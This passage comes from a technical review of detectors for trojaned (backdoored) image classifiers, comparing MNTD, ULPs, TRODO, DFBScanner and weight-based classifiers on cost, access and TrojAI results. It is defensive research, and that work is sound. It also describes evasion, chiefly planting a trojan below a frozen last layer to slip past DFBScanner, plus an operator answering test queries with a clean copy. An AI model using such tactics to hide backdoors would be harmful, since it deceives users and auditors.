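A new architecture often comes with a different list of classes, and a meta-classifier that concatenates all the outputs can't handle this without some adjustment. Ten queries give 50 numbers for a network with five classes and 250 for one with 25, and both class counts occur in TrojAI's round 2. In their standard form, both MNTD and ULPs need a fixed number of features, because their meta-classifiers have one set of weights for each output. A survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), lists this restriction for only one of the two methods.

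The order of the classes also matters. For example, one litmus pattern might mainly reveal trojans that target the stop-sign class, so the meta-classifier puts a large weight on the stop-sign logit for that pattern. If another supplier's network lists the stop sign in a different position, that weight applies to another sign's logit, and the detector may miss the trojan.

This problem follows from how the detectors work, but its effect on accuracy is unknown. It could explain some of the failures on TrojAI, though not ULPs' results on Odysseus, where all the CIFAR-10 networks have the same ten classes.

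Sorting each query's scores from largest to smallest would make the order of the classes irrelevant, and using only the top five would keep the number of scores constant. But the meta-classifier would lose the information about which class responded to which pattern, and the simple classifier in ULPs may depend on it.

### Training on more designs

The most direct remedy is to include many designs among the shadow models. Oh and colleagues tested how well kennen copes when the training networks don't cover the target. They expressed the result as the share of the improvement over chance that survives:

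normalised accuracy = (accuracy on unfamiliar networks − chance) / (accuracy on familiar networks − chance)

If chance is 35% and accuracy on familiar networks is 80%, for example, a normalised accuracy of 80% means that the method gets 71% right on unfamiliar ones. The table gives the normalised accuracy in per cent, for real images (kennen-o) and learned ones (kennen-io):

| Training networks | Test networks | kennen-o | kennen-io |
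|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 convolutional layers | 4 convolutional layers | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 2 or 3 convolutional and 2 or 3 fully connected layers | 4 of each | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| SGD or Adam as training algorithm | RMSprop | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| SGD or Adam, batches of 64 or 128 | RMSprop, batches of 256 | 64.2 | 70.0 |
| Two quarters of the data | The other two quarters | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| A quarter of the data | Half or all of it | 81.7 | 86.8 |

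Learned images did better than real ones in every row, usually by about five points, which suggests that learned queries are not inherently more fragile than ordinary inputs. Oh and colleagues had no explanation for the difference. The largest loss came from an unfamiliar training algorithm and batch size rather than from deeper networks, which is another reason not to attribute every failure on someone else's networks to architecture. But adding a fourth layer is a small change compared with switching from VGG to ResNet.

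Oh and colleagues advise covering every attribute the target might have. Their perturbation experiments also support using a mix of network families. With one network from each family, the perturbations fooled the targets 82.2% of the time on average, close to the 86.2% they reached when the family was known. This corresponds to a defender whose shadow models include the target's family, and it doesn't show what would happen with a family missing from the collection.

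Xu and colleagues suggest finding out the target's architecture first. A defender could identify the family with a method like kennen and then use queries tuned for it. In Oh and colleagues' attack, perturbations for the predicted family fooled 85.7% of the targets, only half a percentage point less than if every prediction had been correct. However, the defender would need shadow models for every family and would have to check that a trojan doesn't disturb the identification.

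### Making different networks comparable

Training networks with many architectures takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also tried to make the existing networks more varied or their outputs more alike. Of these methods, the random dropout that Kolouri and colleagues apply to their shadow models needs the least compute, but they report no results without it, so its contribution is unknown.

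DREAM, by Li and colleagues, addresses a related problem, which is that kennen does badly on networks trained on another style of image. It learns from networks trained on several styles and looks for output features that stay the same across styles but still reveal the attribute of interest. A trojan detector could similarly look for features that separate trojaned from clean networks without revealing the architecture. This would help only if trojans leave a common sign across architectures, because removing everything specific to an architecture would also remove any sign of a trojan that is specific to it.

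Visual prompting, the technique behind the pixel borders in BPROM, gives all the networks the same new task. The defender can then compare how well they perform it, even if their original classes have nothing in common. The new task can be very different from the original one. Huang and colleagues cite an example in which a classifier of everyday photographs is adapted to detect melanoma, a skin cancer.

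The benefit is less certain for architecture. Unlike a fixed query, a border learned separately for each target model can fit that model's design. But some designs may be harder to adapt than others even when they are clean, and BPROM treats poor adaptation as a sign of a trojan, so it could flag a clean network by mistake.

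## What do these detectors cost, what access do they need, and how do they compare with other methods?

The main cost of learned queries is training the shadow models, and covering more architectures multiplies it. After that, inspecting a network takes milliseconds.

### Preparation and inspection

Xu and colleagues timed MNTD and its baselines on digit classifiers with patch triggers, using a single RTX 2080 graphics card. Each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train, and training the queries and meta-classifier took another 125 seconds. For 4,096 shadow models, that makes

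4,096 × 12 + 125 = 49,277 seconds

or about 13.7 hours. MNTD then needed only 2.6 milliseconds per network. The baselines need no shadow models, but they repeat their whole procedure for every network. If a baseline takes t seconds per network, MNTD takes less time in total once the number of networks exceeds 49,277 / (t − 0.0026):

| Baseline | Seconds per network | Networks needed before MNTD is faster overall |
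|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 738.5 | 67 |
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2 | 862 |
| Spectral signatures | 42.6 | 1,159 |
| Activation clustering | 27.1 | 1,817 |

The preparation time excludes the 512 shadow models that Xu and colleagues trained for validation. Including them would add 1.7 hours and raise the number of networks at which MNTD matches Neural Cleanse in total time from about 860 to about 970. The speed of the trigger search affects this threshold more. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), Yu, Fang and colleagues measured 231 seconds per network for Neural Cleanse on their own digit classifiers. At that speed, the threshold would be about 210 networks.

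For ULPs, Kolouri and colleagues compared detection times with those of their simplified trigger search, using one P100 graphics card:

| Networks | ULPs | Trigger search | Pairs of classes to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 ms | 3 minutes | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 ms | 4 minutes | 90 |
| Traffic signs | 20 ms | 30 minutes | 1,806 |

On traffic signs, ULPs are 90,000 times faster than the search, which is slow because it tries every pair of source and target classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 39,800 pairs, so even at one second per pair, the search would take 11 hours per network. The original Neural Cleanse needs only one search per label, but Yu, Fang and colleagues still measured 73 minutes per network on traffic signs and more than a day on Tiny-ImageNet.

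These comparisons leave out the time to train the example networks, which is probably much longer for ULPs than for MNTD. MNTD's shadow models train quickly because they use only 1,200 digit images, while ULPs learn from full-strength networks. Oh and colleagues needed about five minutes to train each of their digit classifiers. At that rate, training the 900 networks that Kolouri and colleagues used to tune their MNIST patterns would take 75 hours. ULPs would then save time over a three-minute trigger search only after checking about 1,500 networks.

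### Fewer shadow models

A defender can shorten the preparation by training fewer shadow models, since 128 of each kind still gave MNTD a good, though somewhat lower, AUC on digits and photographs. With 256 digit models, preparation takes about 53 minutes, and MNTD takes less total time than Neural Cleanse after 56 networks instead of 862. A defender with a few hundred networks to check might well accept a lower AUC to save that time.

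The number of shadow models needed depends on the task and the detector. About 100 were probably too few for ULPs in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. For harder tasks, each shadow model takes longer to train, and the defender may need more of them.

### What black-box access has to include

MNTD and ULPs need a score for every class, which is a lot for black-box access. Oh and colleagues' experiments on inferring a network's design suggest roughly how much a defender would lose with less information. In those experiments, the ranking of the classes alone kept 90% of the improvement over chance that full probabilities gave, while the top class alone kept only 12%.

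The loss could be smaller or larger for trojan detection, which is a different task. The top class alone may reveal the trojan if a query is close enough to the trigger to make the network choose the target class, but it will usually hide small shifts in the scores, if the detector relies on those. Training would also be harder with only labels, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the label unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

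Like MNTD, DeepInspect (2019) is a model-level detector that works without the weights. Xu and colleagues list it as needing only black-box access and, unlike MNTD, no clean data. It reconstructs substitute training data from the network, then trains a generator to produce possible triggers. Xu and colleagues did not test it because its code was not public and the procedure was complicated, so their results don't show how MNTD compares with its closest black-box alternative.

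For text models, even access to full output scores isn't enough to run MNTD's tuned queries, because these are lists of numbers that may not match any real word. Someone who has the network's file can insert them after the layer that converts words to numbers, but a customer of a service that accepts only text can't. Replacing each list with the nearest real word might work, but it would change the queries, and Xu and colleagues didn't try it.

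Learned images don't have this problem, but a dishonest operator who noticed how unnatural they look could use a clean copy of the network to answer such inputs and the trojaned one for everything else. This can't happen with a downloaded network, but a user who has downloaded one also has its weights and can choose from a much wider range of detectors.

### The methods that did best in TrojAI

Most of the recent progress has come from white-box detectors. In the final report on the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues name weight analysis and trigger reconstruction as the two main strategies for finding trojans in finished models. They consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger, although it takes a lot of computation. Weight analysis is fast and needs no inputs. It works best on smaller models when the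 defender has reference models to compare against, but it does much worse on large, complex models, where a trojan's traces are too faint to detect statistically.

Learned queries are neither of these. Their main advantage is that they don't need a network's weights, but this didn't help in the competition because entrants had the networks' files. The programme's results are therefore good evidence about what to do with white-box access, but weaker evidence about what works without it.

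Reese and colleagues also found that clean networks can develop "natural" trojans. For example, a network might learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Trigger reconstruction may find such a shortcut in a clean network and mistake it for a planted trigger. Learned queries might handle these shortcuts better, because clean shadow models would often contain them too, so training would discourage the meta-classifier from treating them as signs of a trojan. Nobody seems to have tested this.

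Reese and colleagues judge traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. There are too many possible text inputs, and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. A detector with learned queries would also need many shadow models, each a language model with or without a trojan.

### A detector that optimises inputs for each network

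TRODO, the detector that Mirzaei and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, also optimises inputs, but it does so separately for each suspect network. It starts with images unlike those in the training data, such as heavily distorted photographs. A clean network should be unsure about these, so with ten classes its highest probability will be near 0.1. TRODO then changes each image slightly, by following the gradient, to raise that highest probability. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that a trojan leaves "blind spots" where a network becomes confident about unfamiliar images, so the same amount of change should raise the confidence of a trojaned network more. The network's score is

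S = average of (highest probability after the change − highest probability before it)

They choose the size of the change so that a clean network reaches an average probability of 0.5. If a clean network starts at 0.1, its score is the increase, 0.4. A suspect network that goes from 0.1 to 0.8 scores 0.7.

On the TRODO paper's own collection of networks, TRODO classified 90.7% correctly when all triggered images went to one class and 87.5% for all-to-all attacks, compared with 58.1% and 23.8% for MNTD. Without any clean training data, TRODO classified about 79% correctly in both settings. The comparison did not include ULPs.

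This comparison is uneven because TRODO needs the suspect network's gradients, and therefore white-box access. The main text also doesn't specify which shadow models MNTD learned from. If they were the usual ones from jumbo learning, the result shows mainly that MNTD transfers poorly to new attacks and better-trained networks. If Mirzaei and colleagues retrained MNTD on networks like those in the test, the result is much stronger evidence against the method itself.

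TRODO is slower than MNTD at inspection but needs no shadow models. On the first five image-classification rounds of TrojAI, it took 107 to 194 seconds per network and classified 77% to 86% correctly. On Round 11, it took 984 seconds per network and classified 61% correctly.

### A detector that takes one millisecond

Fast inspection is no longer unique to learned queries. DFBScanner, which Yu, Fang and colleagues introduced in 2026, takes about one millisecond per network on a CPU. It uses only the weights of the final layer and never runs the network. Like HTell, it relies on the changes a trojan usually makes to the target class's weights or constant term.

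For each class, DFBScanner computes statistics such as the average weight, the spread of the weights and the size of the constant. Yu, Fang and colleagues defined 62 of these measures and selected the most useful ones for each architecture and dataset. Averaging them gives one score per class. DFBScanner then compares the list of scores s with the average list c for clean networks, using the cosine similarity:

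similarity = Σ sᵢcᵢ / ( √(Σ sᵢ²) · √(Σ cᵢ²) )

Suppose clean three-class networks have an average score of 0.5 for each class. A suspect network with the same scores has a similarity of 1 to these averages, while one with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 has a similarity of about 0.96. DFBScanner flags a network whose similarity is below a cut-off and names the class with the highest score as the target.

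In a test on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean networks, DFBScanner caught 97.2% of the trojaned ones and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones. Neural Cleanse caught 45.3% and wrongly flagged 13.8%. On a larger set of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean networks, DFBScanner caught about the same share as in the first test and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. Yu, Fang and colleagues review MNTD and ULPs as earlier work but didn't run either, so these results don't show how DFBScanner compares with learned queries.

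DFBScanner also needs preparation. Its developers chose the measures and cut-offs using 160 clean and 864 trojaned networks, about as many as ULPs need. But they tried another version without labelled examples, for a defender who has downloaded several networks with the same design and task. This version compares the networks with one another and flags the outliers. When each of 18 such groups contained one trojaned network, it found all 18 and raised one false alarm among the 382 clean networks. When each group contained three, it found 51 of 54 and raised no false alarms.

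An attacker can evade DFBScanner quite easily by training a clean network, freezing its last layer, and then planting the trojan in the earlier layers. This reduced the share of trojaned networks caught to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. It also lowered clean accuracy by two to three percentage points and the trigger's success rate by eight to nine. The attacker needs to know only that DFBScanner examines the last layer, whereas evading ordinary MNTD in the way Xu and colleagues tested requires knowing the queries and the meta-classifier, which the defender can keep secret.

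### Learning from weights instead of answers

A meta-classifier can also take a network's weights as input instead of its answers. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier, like the one in ULPs, on the weights of clean and trojaned networks. They trained a separate classifier for each architecture so that every network had the same list of weights. Because a network can have millions of weights, they measured how well each weight alone separated clean networks from trojaned ones and kept the 1,000 whose AUC was furthest from 0.5.

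If the networks were all adapted from one public model, it helped to subtract that model's weights, leaving only the changes made in the adaptation. Networks trained from scratch pose another problem, because their hidden neurons can be in any order. Three neurons with weights 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9 in one network might appear as 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5 in another that computes the same function. Sorting the weights makes the two lists identical. Learned queries avoid this problem, since reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change a network's answers.

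Sorting mattered a great deal on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which provided 250 labelled networks for each of four tasks, with trojans designed to be hard to detect:

| Networks | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training networks, far fewer than the thousands in MNTD's main tests. On small classifiers of clothing pictures, 20 networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95. In a TrojAI round with language tasks, each detector had only about 23 training networks, and many did poorly. Adding the round's released test networks made the training sets about four times as large and brought the average AUC to 0.77.

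Their standard version, without sorting, reached AUCs between 0.89 and 1.00 on five of the six TrojAI rounds with a public leaderboard. On the sixth, Round 13, it got 0.52, barely better than guessing. The training and test networks in that round had different triggers and came from different distributions. The only Round 13 entry with an AUC above 0.8 used a form of trigger reconstruction, which searches the suspect network itself and so depends less on suitable examples. MNTD and ULPs also learn from example networks, so they share the weakness seen in Round 13.

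Huster and colleagues didn't test MNTD or ULPs. A classifier trained on weights suits different situations from these query-based methods, because it can't inspect a network whose weights are hidden.

### Were MNTD and ULPs retrained?

A meta-classifier can look bad simply because somebody tested it on networks unlike its shadow models. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) had already warned that MNTD can fail without any deliberate evasion, when ordinary factors such as the task or architecture change. A published comparison is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers trained the baseline. Besides the tests on Odysseus and TrojAI networks by Edraki and colleagues, these are the main comparisons since 2021:

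| Comparison | Detector | Result | Retrained on suitable networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2021 | ULPs | 55% to 71% correct | Yes, but on only about 100 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | MNTD | AUC of 92% and 95.5% on CIFAR-10, against 100% for BPROM | No, they quoted the original results |
| Huster and colleagues, 2024 | neither | – | – |
| Mirzaei and colleagues, 2024 | MNTD | 58.1% and 23.8% correct | Not specified in the main text |
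| Popovic and colleagues, 2025 | MNTD | worse than their trigger search | Apparently not; the synthetic trojans differed from the real ones |
| Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026 | neither | – | – |

None of these comparisons gives MNTD or ULPs a large set of shadow models that closely match the test networks. That is a fair test for a buyer who knows too little about a network's origin to train matching shadow models. It is less fair for an organisation that inspects many networks from similar suppliers and can train such models in advance.

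### Who would use learned queries

Someone who has downloaded one network has little reason to train thousands of others to check it. A trigger search takes about a minute on a small digit classifier and, if it succeeds, also identifies the target class. Someone with many downloaded networks can screen them with DFBScanner or a classifier trained on weights, then run a trigger search on the suspicious ones.

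Learned queries make the most sense for an auditor who has to check many networks for the same task and can submit inputs and see all the scores but not the weights. For example, several suppliers might offer competing image classifiers as online services and refuse to hand over the files. The auditor would need to train shadow models of similar designs and, ideally, get some known clean networks from each supplier to set the cut-off.

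MNTD needs separate preparation for each task, so it saves time over Neural Cleanse only when many networks perform the same task. By Xu and colleagues' timings, preparing MNTD to check 100 networks for each of 20 tasks would take about 11 days, even if every task took as little time as digit recognition. Neural Cleanse would check all 2,000 networks in 32 hours. With 10,000 networks for a single task, MNTD would finish in less than 14 hours, while Neural Cleanse would need 6.6 days. If MNTD flagged 5% of those networks, an auditor with white-box access could run Neural Cleanse on the 500 flagged networks in another eight hours. This would remove some false alarms, but it would also clear any trojaned network that only MNTD had caught.

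Sharing finished queries would let many users benefit from one round of training, but it would also reveal the queries to attackers. An organisation that trains the shadow models would therefore do better to run the inspections itself. It could then keep the queries secret, or use the robust version of MNTD to tune new ones for each batch. On digit classifiers, this tuning should take about as long as the original training, which took 125 seconds.
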